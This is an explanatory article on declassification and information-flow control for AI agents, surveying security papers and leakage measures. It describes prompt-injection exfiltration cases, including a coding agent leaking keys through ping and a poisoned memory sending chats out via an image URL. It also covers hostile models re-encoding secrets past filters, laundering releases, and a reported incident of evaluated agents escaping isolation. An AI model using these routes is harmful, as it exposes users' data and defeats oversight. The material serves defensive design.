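# Declassification interfaces for AI agents: when bounded summaries of protected data are safe and when they leak

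## What a declassification interface is and why agents need one

In computer security, declassification is the deliberate release of some information from protected data to a recipient that isn't cleared to see all of it. A declassification interface is the declared point in a system through which these releases pass. Researchers first studied declassification in ordinary programs that handle secrets, and now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. An agent often needs a fact or two from a document that it should not read in full.

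*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses the running example of an agent that must send an invoice to the person who approves payments. A trusted gateway, meaning software outside the agent, fetches the invoice, stores it separately and gives the agent the reference ID INV_42 and the summary "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The agent uses the summary to plan and asks for INV_42 to be sent to the approver. Another trusted component checks the request, replaces the ID with the real document and sends it to the approver, who is cleared to read all of it. The agent never sees the rest of the invoice, such as the vendor's bank account number.

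The ID is an unpredictable string that the agent can pass along but not open, and it contains none of the invoice's content. The line beside it declassifies some of that content. It is a bounded summary, which is a release limited in length, fields, type or number of possible values.

Some tasks don't need the summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response complete it whatever the data are. Forwarding every invoice to the same approver is such a task, and the agent needs only each invoice's ID. But if invoices above $4,000 go to a director, or those due this week go first, the agent has to learn something about the amount or the date.

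### How an agent works, and where the data goes

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Without a gateway, a tool that reads invoices would put the full text of each invoice it reads into the conversation, and every later query would include that text.

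The conversation also mixes instructions with data, because the user's request and the vendor's invoice reach the model as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the model will read. Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to email the ten latest invoices to an outside address. A model that follows it will request that action with the user's own permissions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that an injection or a model's mistake can cause anything the agent can do at a user's request.

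Data can leave an agent by routes that are hard to notice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on real products. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and pass them to the network command ping, which it could run without asking the user. Ping then sent the keys out in an address lookup. In another, a web page or document planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory feature, and the macOS app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker in the web address of an invisible image. Checking the visible answers would not have revealed the leaks. Security researchers call any place where data leaves a system or takes effect a sink, and an agent has many.

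Some of these are internal. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The study ran 1,000 scenarios on five models. In multi-agent runs, messages between agents leaked protected fields 68.8% of the time and final outputs 27.2%. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed a leak in 41.7% of runs, or about three in five of the runs that leaked at all. The benchmark uses a strict standard that counts a field as leaked if one agent passes it to another without need, even inside the same organisation. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old enough that the rates may not hold for current ones, but an audit of final outputs alone will miss leaks that occur only in internal messages, whichever model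 is used.

Having the filter watch every channel helps against carelessness, but much less against a hostile model, which can translate a bank account number, spell it out in words, or encode it in a choice between harmless sentences. Ma and Schmid argue that once unrestricted plaintext is inside a hostile program, later checks cannot stop that program from re-encoding it for another channel. Even without hostility, deleting sensitive words is a weak defence. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe an agent that knows why a user is unavailable, while the coordinator needs only one feasible meeting time. Deleting the word "medical" leaves the pattern of absences, which may reveal the reason. Releasing only one time slot is safer.

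### Three recipients

Releasing "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday" may or may not be harmless, depending on who receives it. Research on agents makes three quite different assumptions about the recipient.

The mildest assumption is that an outside party sees only what the agent sends. In the threat model of Costa and colleagues, an adversary can plant text in the material that tools fetch and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see what the model reads or writes. The agent can then read the whole invoice without a breach. A breach occurs if the agent sends part of the invoice out in an email or a web request, so the summary in the outgoing message is the one that needs checking.

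A hijacked but otherwise honest model is one that its operator has reason to trust and that runs on sound software, but that has followed an injected instruction. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted but the data sources cannot. The program around the model still works and refuses forbidden calls. A short summary helps because the model cannot reveal a bank account number that never entered its conversation.

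The harshest case is an agent program that is hostile throughout. Ma and Schmid assume it can forge requests, change recipients, replay old approvals and guess reference IDs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, treat the cloud-hosted model as possibly colluding with the attacker, and so count the model's own conversation as an unauthorised destination. Under this assumption, the adversary has the vendor, the amount and the date as soon as the gateway returns them, so only the data the gateway withholds is protected. The assumption has some basis in practice. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses, agents in an internal evaluation got around their isolation and compromised systems at both companies.

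A summary can therefore be safe under one assumption and a leak under another. If the gateway showed the agent the bank account number and a reliable check then kept it out of every email, the outside party would not learn the number, but a hostile program would already have it.

### Labels

File permissions control who may open the invoice, but they do not control what a program does with the contents afterwards (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*). Information-flow control tries to fill that gap by attaching labels that move with the data.

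A confidentiality label records who may read something. It can simply mark an item as public or secret, or it can list the permitted readers. When a program combines two items, only people who could read both may read the result. Microsoft illustrates this with an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the system will not let the agent send it to Marco automatically.

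An integrity label records how much to trust the source of the data. Combined data takes the least trusted label among its sources, so anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality labels to the Bell–LaPadula model and integrity labels to the Biba model, both classic models of computer security.

The invoice might have a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers, {clerk, approver}, and the integrity label "untrusted", because an outside vendor wrote it. Before each tool call, the system compares the labels with policy. Sending the invoice to the approver passes the confidentiality check, but sending it to a stranger fails, whatever instruction the model was following. The check limits what the injection can achieve, though it does not prevent the injection.

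Labels only get stricter. "Due Friday" comes from the invoice, so it inherits the label of the entire invoice, although it reveals far less. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this as label creep and judge that it makes systems that label data as they run "too restrictive to be generally useful". An agent that has read a few confidential documents is soon allowed to write to almost nobody. Declassifying means deliberately lowering a confidentiality label, which someone must have the authority to do.

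### Why no useful summary passes the strict test

The strictest standard of confidentiality is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that changing the protected data changes nothing the recipient can observe. Write x for the contents of the invoice and D(x) for what the gateway shows the agent. If everything else stays the same, noninterference demands

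D(x) = D(x′) for every pair of possible invoices x and x′.

For a gateway that uses randomness, the two sides must have the same probability distribution.

If the amount changes from $4.2k to $9.8k, the line changes too, so the summary fails noninterference. It still fails without the amount, because the vendor and the due date also vary from one invoice to the next. Even a yes or no on whether payment is due this week fails, because the answer is yes for some invoices and no for others. Noninterference treats small leaks the same as large ones, so shortening the summary doesn't bring it any closer to passing. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (2012) states that a program violates noninterference if it conveys even one bit of secret information. The only D that passes is a constant, such as "an invoice has arrived" for every invoice, which is useless to an agent that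 must route large invoices differently from small ones.

The same difficulty affects everything the agent does after it reads protected data. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive for agents, because it would in effect forbid any tool call with publicly visible results once a tool might have read something secret. They enforce a weaker property that stops direct copying but still lets an observer infer a little from the sequence of tool calls.

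Systems much simpler than agents also have to reveal some information about secrets. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the examples of a database that publishes an average salary and a login screen that rejects a wrong password. The average depends on every secret salary, and the rejection rules out one candidate password. Neither system would be useful without these leaks, so practical systems deliberately allow some.

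*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a declassifier for agents as trusted code that issues a narrow release of a declared type, such as a time interval, a file path or a choice from a short list. A model may propose the value, but the trusted code checks it before issuing the release, which records its source, its permitted destination and the code that authorised it. The paper mostly addresses keeping hostile text away from consequential actions, but a release meant to protect secrets needs the same details. Explicit rules should determine which releases the code allows.

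Kolluri and colleagues considered adding declassification to their agent but left it out because they judged that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to ask a person to approve individual tool calls. That is reasonable for rare and sensitive releases, but harder to sustain for an agent that handles hundreds of invoices a week. Microsoft warns that constant approval requests scale poorly and make people less vigilant. A person who clicks "allow" is also declassifying the data, perhaps with less thought than the author of a rule would have given it.

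### The military precedent

Military computer systems faced this problem decades earlier. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* describes US Defense Department systems in "multilevel" operation, which held some information that some of their users were not cleared to see. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory of noninterference was developed, the theory gave the policies of such systems a formal basis.

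A cruder arrangement, system-high mode, treats everything on a machine as having the highest classification of anything on it. An unclassified memo on a secret machine counts as secret, and it can move to an unclassified network only after reliable human review. Practitioners considered automatic downgrading from such a machine unreliable because a filter has to judge a file by its content or format, and the machine might have corrupted either.

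An agent that has read the raw invoice is in much the same position. Any sentence it writes could contain the account number in a disguised form, and a later filter can examine only what the suspect agent wrote. The gateway avoids this by working from the stored original before the agent has handled it. Some risk remains because the vendor wrote the original. If the vendor-name field contains an account number, a gateway that copies the field will release the number even though it is following its rule correctly.

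For every release mechanism, Sabelfeld and Sands ask whether an attacker can use it to extract more than its designers intended. In the invoice example, the designers intend to release the vendor, amount and date.

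## Rules that decide which releases are permitted

Naming those three fields leaves much of the policy unspecified. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. If the policy doesn't fix which four, an attacker can request different digits each time and piece together the whole number. Security researchers call this laundering, which means using a permitted release to extract data the policy was meant to protect.

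### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies along four dimensions: what information comes out, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A policy on *what* may be released divides the possible secrets into groups, and the recipient must not be able to tell apart secrets in the same group. If the gateway may reveal the amount only to the nearest hundred dollars, invoices for $4,180 and $4,230 with the same vendor and due date belong to one group, and the agent must get the same line for both. Noninterference puts all possible invoices in a single group, while full disclosure puts each in its own.

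A policy on *who* might give the finance department control of the summary and leave the agent and the vendor no say. Some systems write the owner's name into the label and let only that owner relax the label. An outsider might still influence the owner's releases, and robust declassification, described below, addresses this.

Policies on *where* let data flow from secret storage to a declassifier, and from the declassifier to the public, but never directly from secret storage to the public. If the gateway is the only declassifier, a debugging log that prints the due date breaks the policy, even though the due date is an approved field. Policies on *when* tie the release to an event or a time. For example, the gateway might reveal the amount only after the warehouse has confirmed delivery. Sabelfeld and Sands also classify rules as "when" policies if they make a leak very slow or very improbable,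 such as rules that protect a secret only against an attacker with limited computing time.

The dimensions can serve as an audit form. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* report a case study of a program of about 4,500 lines for poker between computers that don't trust each other. Its programmers listed 14 points where the program declassifies data and recorded what, who and where for each. For instance, a player releases their own secret encryption key at the verification stage. The same form for the invoice gateway would have three rows, one for each field.

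### Tests for the rules themselves

A rule can look sensible and still permit a program that leaks. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore propose four principles as sanity checks on any formal definition of a secure release.

*Semantic consistency* requires that a program's security classification stay the same if code that declassifies nothing is replaced with code that behaves the same way. For example, a secure gateway should still count as secure after a programmer replaces its date-parsing routine with an equivalent one.

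*Conservativity* requires the security definition to be equivalent to noninterference for programs that declassify nothing. For example, a gateway with no approved fields must show the agent the same message for every invoice.

*Monotonicity of release* means that adding a declassification to a secure program cannot make it insecure. If finance approves the currency as a fourth field, a gateway that complied before should still comply. Some definitions violate this principle because they assume that an observer can see when declassification occurs. Suppose the gateway runs its release routine only for invoices above $10,000. An observer who sees the routine run learns that the amount exceeds $10,000, even if the routine returns nothing new.

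*Non-occlusion* requires that an approved release not hide another leak. To show why this principle is needed, Sabelfeld and Sands construct a deliberately naive rule that satisfies the other three principles. Under this rule, a program is secure if, for any two runs, either both look the same to the observer or at least one includes a declassification. A gateway that has properly released the due date may then also print the bank account number.

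Eight of the ten definitions they check fail at least one principle. They don't reject a definition for failing, because some policies depend on the form of the code by design, but they think a failure may indicate a vulnerability and should be explained.

### Delimited release

The best-known rule about *what* is delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, propose as a defence against laundering. The programmer marks the expressions that the program may declassify, which they call escape hatches. Write e₁, …, eₙ for these expressions and M₁ and M₂ for two possible starting states of the program's memory that contain the same public data. The program satisfies delimited release if, for every such pair,

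eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i ⟹ the observer sees the same outputs from M₁ and M₂.

For the gateway, let E(x) stand for the approved facts about invoice x: its vendor, its rounded amount and its due date. The condition becomes

E(x) = E(x′) ⟹ D(x) = D(x′).

Noninterference requires D(x) = D(x′) for all pairs, but delimited release requires it only for pairs that agree on the approved facts. If the programmer approves nothing, every pair trivially agrees and the two conditions are the same. The definition applies only to runs that finish, regardless of how long they take.

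Delimited release catches laundering attacks because it evaluates the approved expressions on the *starting* memory. Suppose a program may release the average of two salaries, h₁ and h₂. A laundering attack copies h₁ over h₂ and then releases the "average", which now equals the first salary. The release statement looks the same as the approved one. But if the salaries start as 2 and 3 in one case and 3 and 2 in another, the true average is 2.5 in both, so the observer should see no difference between them. The program without the copy outputs 2.5 both times, while the attacking program outputs 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, which violates delimited release.

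A compromised gateway could do the same to an invoice by copying the account number into the variable for the amount and then releasing "the amount". Two invoices that differ only in their account numbers would then produce different lines, which violates the condition.

Sabelfeld and Myers also analyze an electronic wallet that may reveal whether its balance covers the price of an item. In normal use, the wallet reveals one yes or no for each purchase. The attack puts the comparison in a loop, setting the price to successively smaller powers of two and subtracting from the balance each one that it covers. Together, the answers give the original balance in binary. Delimited release rejects this program as well, because the approved expression compares the original balance with the original price, and the program changes both before comparing them.

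A type system, a set of rules that checks a program before it runs, can enforce the condition automatically. Its main restriction is that, before the release, a program may not alter any variable used in an approved expression. Every program that passes is provably secure, but the check also rejects some secure programs. For example, if the policy approves the exact amount and the gateway rounds the stored figure before releasing it, the type system rejects the program even though it reveals less than the policy allows.

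Delimited release has weaknesses that matter for a summary. It cannot express an exclusive choice between two separately approved fields. If the gateway may reveal the amount or the due date but never both, the definition treats both as released. It also ignores how hard a calculation is to reverse. Suppose a policy approves releasing a hash of the account number, which is a scrambled value that is hard to reverse. If no two account numbers share a hash, the policy in effect approves releasing the number itself. Sabelfeld and Sands show that a program can release such a hash, then print the secret in full, and still satisfy the definition.

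The definition's remaining weakness is that it violates non-occlusion, because it collects approved expressions from the entire program, including code that never runs. Suppose the gateway contains an old test routine that declassifies the account number but is never called. The account number is still on the approved list, so the working part of the gateway may print it. A rule about *where* the release happens would help, since the print statement is not the approved release point. Askarov and Sabelfeld combine rules about what is released and where in *Localized Delimited Release* because they consider such combinations important for preventing laundering.

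### When an attacker steers the release

Delimited release doesn't account for who influences the program, but an older condition, robust declassification, does. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed it in 2001. They required that an active attacker, who interferes with the system, learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. The attacker must not be able to affect whether a release happens or what it contains.

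*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives a one-line violation, p := u × s. We can read p as a public output, s as a secret and u as a number that the attacker supplies. The output reveals nothing if u is 0 and equals the secret if u is 1.

The invoice case requires an attacker who can write part of the document but cannot read the rest. Suppose the vendor copies item descriptions from a subcontractor, and the subcontractor also controls the agent that receives the summary. The gateway normally reports the amount, but its designers let it choose the field that "best describes" the invoice, and the item description affects that choice. The subcontractor adds a request for the payment details to an item description. The table shows the summary for two invoices that differ only in the account number.

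| Vendor's account number | Description is "40 m of cable" | Description is "40 m of cable. Report the payment details." |
|---|---|---|
| ends in 1111 | amount $4.2k | account ending 1111 |
| ends in 2222 | amount $4.2k | account ending 2222 |

With the harmless description the subcontractor cannot tell the two invoices apart, and with the hostile one it can. Write D(x, a) for the summary of an invoice with protected contents x and attacker-written text a. Robustness requires, for all x, x′, a and a′,

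D(x, a) = D(x′, a) ⟹ D(x, a′) = D(x′, a′).

The table violates this. The fix is to have the gateway's fixed code or the user's request determine the field, so that the description has no influence on the choice.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic apply the idea to a programming language in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. Their checker allows a declassification only if trusted sources alone determined both the data and the decision to release it. An ordinary invoice fails this check because the whole document is labelled untrusted, so the gateway could not release even the amount.

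Endorsement solves this problem by letting trusted code deliberately raise the integrity label of some data. For example, the gateway could check that the amount is a number and matches a purchase order, then treat it as trusted. Myers and colleagues call the resulting guarantee qualified robustness. It is weaker because the attacker keeps a limited ability to affect what is released. Sabelfeld and Sands found that qualified robustness also fails non-occlusion, one of their four tests. Full robustness passes all four, but only if the attacker is assumed to observe more than is usual.

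Endorsement also opens a new route for attack. Suppose an agent holds the reference ID ACCT_7 for the vendor's account number but cannot read the number itself. The gateway lets the agent choose the subject line of a public payment notice and treats that line as the agent's own wording. A hostile agent submits ACCT_7 as the subject line. If the gateway replaces the ID with the stored value before publishing, the notice reveals the account number, even though the agent never saw it.

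*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, blocks this kind of attack with a condition called transparent endorsement. A system may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. The agent could not read the account number, so the gateway may not accept the number as the agent's wording. Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. The paper presents a small programming language and proves that the language enforces all three properties.

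Testing for these properties is harder than testing for an ordinary leak, because refuting the conditions in *Nonmalleable Information Flow* requires comparing four runs. The table above makes such a comparison, using two secrets and two attacker texts. One suspicious summary in a log cannot establish a violation, so a tester has to vary the secret and the attacker text separately. The theory is also still changing. According to *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm*, the older formalism does not seem to generalise well to later work on programming languages.

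Robust declassification does not limit the size of a leak. A gateway that prints the full account number on every invoice, whatever the description contains, satisfies it because no attacker can change what the gateway does. Myers and colleagues say explicitly that robustness alone does not establish that a release is secure, and they list delimited release among the properties to use alongside it.

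### Agent libOS: one release, one payload

The classic rules apply to programs whose code someone can analyse in advance. An agent decides its next step as it goes, so recent systems check each release when the agent requests it.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, the layer of software through which an agent reaches files, tools and networks. It attaches labels to data and keeps a registry of sinks that the model cannot edit. For a request that sends data out, the information-flow check amounts to

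sources and labels verified ∧ (sink cleared for these labels ∨ exact release available) ∧ integrity high enough.

An exact release is a person's permission for a single transmission. It specifies the process that may send, the operation and the sink that receives the data, and it contains a digest, a short fingerprint of the exact content. It also records the versions of the source documents, their labels, the limits set for the task and a deadline. Suppose a clerk approves sending "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday" to an outside accountant. The permission no longer applies if the agent alters a character, changes the recipient or tries to send the line again, or if the stored invoice changes between approval and sending. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the system treats the permission as used.

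This controls *who*, *where* and *when* quite tightly. The invoice keeps its label throughout, so approving one message does not make the next one easier to send. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate permission, which the model's built-in memory tools cannot request. Messages between agent processes also keep their labels, so an agent cannot avoid the check by handing the invoice to a helper.

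In Zhang's tests, the runtime completed 33 scripted tasks with no unauthorised effects among 119. On the same tasks, a simple wrapper that asked for confirmation before tool calls let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 64. Because the plans were scripted, the comparison tests the enforcement code, not a model's judgement. A separate trial with a live model passed its safety checks in all 12 runs, too few to estimate a failure rate.

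Zhang does not claim a noninterference theorem or any control over what the recipient does after delivery. The system also largely leaves the approver to decide *what* is released. The digest guarantees that the released text matches the approved text, but a hostile agent that has read the account number could encode it in the wording of a harmless-looking line. The clerk would approve the line, and every check would pass.

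### APPA: rulings, sanitisers and casts

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of label creep. It proves that once a message fails a check on its recipients or on the trustworthiness of its data, further reading cannot make it pass, because reading can only make the label more restrictive. The system therefore gives a blocked agent several other ways to proceed, which the operator has registered in advance.

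A *ruling* authorises one exact tool call, much like Zhang's single-use release. A person, a fixed rule or another language model can issue rulings, and a declared mandate limits what each authority may approve. A hijacked model cannot forge or reuse a ruling. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call with unmet release requirements can go ahead only by using up rulings made for that exact call.

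A *sanitiser* is trusted code that computes a cleaner version of the data, for example by removing personal details. The operator declares which label it may accept and which it may produce. For the invoice, a sanitiser could extract the three approved fields and attach a label that lets the agent read them. Of the mechanisms here, the sanitiser is the closest to delimited release, but delimited release is a condition that someone can prove about the code, while APPA assumes the sanitiser is correct.

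A *cast* handles data that arrives without a label, such as output from an old, unannotated tool. The system marks the data's readers as unknown until a check requires them, and then the cast supplies a label. Each cast has a declared ceiling, which is the most permissive label it may return. If the ceiling for invoice attachments is {clerk, approver}, even a faulty cast cannot label an attachment public. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that casts never loosen a label already established and never exceed their ceilings.

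The ceiling doesn't guarantee that a cast returns the correct label. If an attachment is for the approver alone and the cast returns {clerk, approver}, the system lets the clerk receive it. The proof that casting is as safe as full labelling assumes that every cast returns a label at least as strict as the true one. The operator has to establish this for each cast.

APPA can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read a risky document and let it return only values of a fixed form, such as a yes or no, a number within a range or a choice from a list. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that checking the form of an answer does not declassify it, since even a choice from a list can carry information. The check does limit how much the copy can pass back in one answer. The operator decides whether the main agent may treat that answer as less confidential than the document.

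These routes account for much of the system's usefulness. On a benchmark of 20 office workflows, the agent completed 88% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. When the researchers stopped the system from proposing ways around a refusal, completion fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either setting. Across both benchmarks and all three models, the researchers recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. They checked for specified forbidden effects, such as a confidential record reaching the wrong recipient, but did not measure how much the permitted messages revealed.

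### Authorised releases that reveal too much

If someone in finance approves sending the full account number to the agent, robust declassification permits the release as long as no attacker influenced the decision. A single-use release or a ruling also lets the number through if the sink's rules or the authority's mandate allow it. These mechanisms establish that the release was authorised, but they don't limit how much it discloses.

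Delimited release limits disclosure to the approved expressions, so if "the entire invoice" is an approved expression, a gateway that prints the entire invoice complies. Expressions that look narrow can also allow a large leak. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a policy that permits only a test of whether a secret equals a given value. One test of an account number reveals very little, but a recipient who may choose the value and repeat the test can eventually learn the whole number, as if it had been released outright, though much more slowly.

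Enforcing a policy correctly does not reveal whether its author approved the wrong thing. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that a policy captures what users and designers intended is an open research problem. To find out how much the approved fields disclose, the policy's author has to work out how many different summaries the gateway can produce and how far each one narrows down the protected data.

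## How to measure what a summary reveals

Researchers measure these disclosures by treating the summary as a channel, which in communication theory is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with some randomness. Here the input is the protected data and the output is what the recipient sees. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a channel as a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible output. Each entry is the probability P(y | x) of output y when the secret is x, so every row adds up to 1.

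A gateway that uses no randomness has a single 1 in each row. It sorts the secrets into groups, one for each output, and the recipient learns only which group the secret belongs to. For example, if the gateway releases the last digit of a customer's six-digit security code, the million possible codes fall into ten groups of 100,000.

The recipient may also consider some secrets more likely than others. Leakage measures start from a prior, the probability p(x) that the recipient gives each secret x before seeing any output. After seeing output y, the recipient uses Bayes' rule to update this probability to p(x | y) = p(x)P(y | x) / p(y). Leakage measures compare the recipient's knowledge of the secret before and after seeing the output, and they differ because attackers have different goals.

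### Average uncertainty

The oldest measure, mutual information, comes from Claude Shannon's work of the 1940s. It starts from the entropy of the secret,

H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

which is roughly the number of yes/no questions an attacker would need, on average, to pin the secret down. The attacker may ask anything, such as "Is the code below 500,000?" If all codes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. Writing H(X | Y) for the average entropy that remains after the attacker sees the summary Y, the mutual information is

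I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The mutual information between a secret and its summary measures how many fewer yes/no questions, on average, an attacker needs to identify the secret after seeing the summary. For a random six-digit code, releasing the last digit reduces the number by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, and leaves about 16.6.

Averages of this kind suit an engineer who will use a channel many times. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that they fit poorly when an attacker sees only one output, or a few. For example, the average number of well-chosen questions needed to work out a customer's code doesn't measure the chance that a thief will guess it in the one try allowed before the account locks.

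### The chance of guessing in one try

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposes measuring the thief's chance of success directly. Before the release, the best strategy is to guess the likeliest secret, which succeeds with probability

V(X) = maxₓ p(x).

Smith calls this the vulnerability of the secret. After the release, the attacker guesses the likeliest secret given the output. Averaged over the outputs, the chance of success is

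V(X | Y) = Σ_y maxₓ p(x)P(y | x).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(X | Y) / V(X)], the growth of that chance in bits, where each bit is a doubling. Releasing the last digit raises the thief's chance from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, which is again 3.3 bits. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage agree here because all codes are equally likely and the same number of codes end in each digit.

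Smith wrote two small programs to show how far the measures can diverge. Both handle a secret of 8k bits whose values are all equally likely. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. A last-bits program always prints the last k + 1 bits. The mutual information is about k + 0.169 bits for the all-or-nothing program and k + 1 for the last-bits program. With k = 8, the figures are:

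| | All-or-nothing program | Last-bits program |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a 64-bit secret | the whole secret one time in eight, otherwise "1" | always the last 9 bits |
| Mutual information | about 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret afterwards | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The last-bits program is slightly worse by mutual information, although it leaves the secret practically impossible to guess. A gateway that behaved like the all-or-nothing program would reveal one document in eight in full.

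Converting the remaining entropy into a guarantee about guessing, usually with Fano's inequality, doesn't help much. The inequality gives a minimum probability that the attacker guesses wrong. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, Smith calculates a minimum of 81%, but the true probability is above 99.999999%.

Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between programs. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program with one that always prints everything except the last three bits. Their min-entropy leakage is almost the same, since an attacker with one guess succeeds about one time in eight against either. But an attacker with eight guesses always learns the secret from the program that hides three bits. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell when it has revealed the secret and guess only then.

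### Counting the possible outputs

Min-entropy leakage has a simple upper limit. Suppose the summary can take k different values. In the formula for V(X | Y), each output contributes the largest value of p(x)P(y | x). No such product can exceed V(X), because P(y | x) is at most 1 and p(x) is at most V(X). Adding up the k outputs gives

V(X | Y) ≤ k · V(X).

A summary with k possible outputs multiplies the chance of correctly guessing the secret by at most k, so it leaks at most log₂ k bits. This limit is the summary's capacity. The multiplier is exactly k when the summary is deterministic, every output can occur, and the secret is uniformly distributed.

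A yes/no answer has k = 2, so it raises the chance of guessing the six-digit code from 1 in 1,000,000 to at most 2 in 1,000,000. The answer to "Is the code even?" always leaves 500,000 candidates, so a guess succeeds 2 times in a million. The question "Is the code 123456?" works differently. One time in a million the answer is yes and the attacker knows the code. Otherwise the attacker guesses among the other 999,999. The total is

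(1/1,000,000) × 1 + (999,999/1,000,000) × (1/999,999) = 2/1,000,000.

The bound is an average over outputs, so a single lucky answer can still reveal everything. An attacker who halves the remaining candidates with each question finds the code in about 20 answers, while one who guesses a single code at a time usually needs far more.

Text has a much larger capacity. There are 95 printable ASCII characters, counting the space, so 512 of them can carry up to

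512 × log₂ 95 ≈ 3,360 bits.

The figure of 512 is realistic because the gateway that Ma and Schmid tested cuts off each text field at that length. A summary with several fields can therefore carry more.

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, give the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models as 151,665 tokens. A 100-token summary from that vocabulary can carry up to

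100 × log₂ 151,665 ≈ 1,720 bits.

The six-digit code needs about 20 bits, which fit in four characters or two tokens, so a summary one short sentence long could hold the code many times over.

These figures are upper bounds on what a text could carry if someone chose every character to encode the secret. Ordinary sentences use a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and a gateway that fills in a template uses even fewer. Suppose the line about an invoice names one of 200 vendors, one of 100 rounded amounts and one of 30 due dates. It has 200 × 100 × 30 = 600,000 possible values, so it can carry at most about 19.2 bits, whatever its length.

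Capacity also doesn't depend on which secret the summary is about. If the vendor, amount and date have no connection to the customer's code, an honest gateway reveals nothing about the code. But a compromised gateway could assign a different line to each of 600,000 codes, and an accomplice who knew the scheme would guess the code correctly 60% of the time. Capacity is the right measure when nobody can vouch for how the gateway chose the summary, but the actual leakage can be far lower when the rule is known and trustworthy.

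A limit on average information protects less than a limit on the number of outputs. Yuan and colleagues built a system that caps what a cloud-hosted model can learn from answers about a private document. They measure information in nats, units of about 1.44 bits, so the six-digit code holds 13.8 nats. If the answers can reveal at most 4 nats on average, their theorem caps the chance of guessing the code at 34%. A channel with a capacity of 4 nats has about 55 possible outputs, which caps the chance at 55 in a million. As in Smith's example, the gap arises because a system can stay within the average limit while usually revealing nothing and sometimes revealing the whole code.

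### Attackers with other aims

Many attackers don't need the exact secret in one try. A competitor may want an invoice amount to the nearest thousand dollars, and a fraudster may have three attempts at a code. To cover such cases, researchers replace the chance of a correct guess with a gain function g(w, x), which states how much the attacker gains from action w when the secret is x. The attacker chooses the action with the highest expected gain, so the formulas become

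V_g(X) = max_w Σₓ p(x)g(w, x)

V_g(X | Y) = Σ_y max_w Σₓ p(x)P(y | x)g(w, x).

The g-leakage, log₂ [V_g(X | Y) / V_g(X)], is the logarithm of the factor by which the summary Y multiplies an attacker's expected gain from the best action. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which a correct guess of the secret X is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0.

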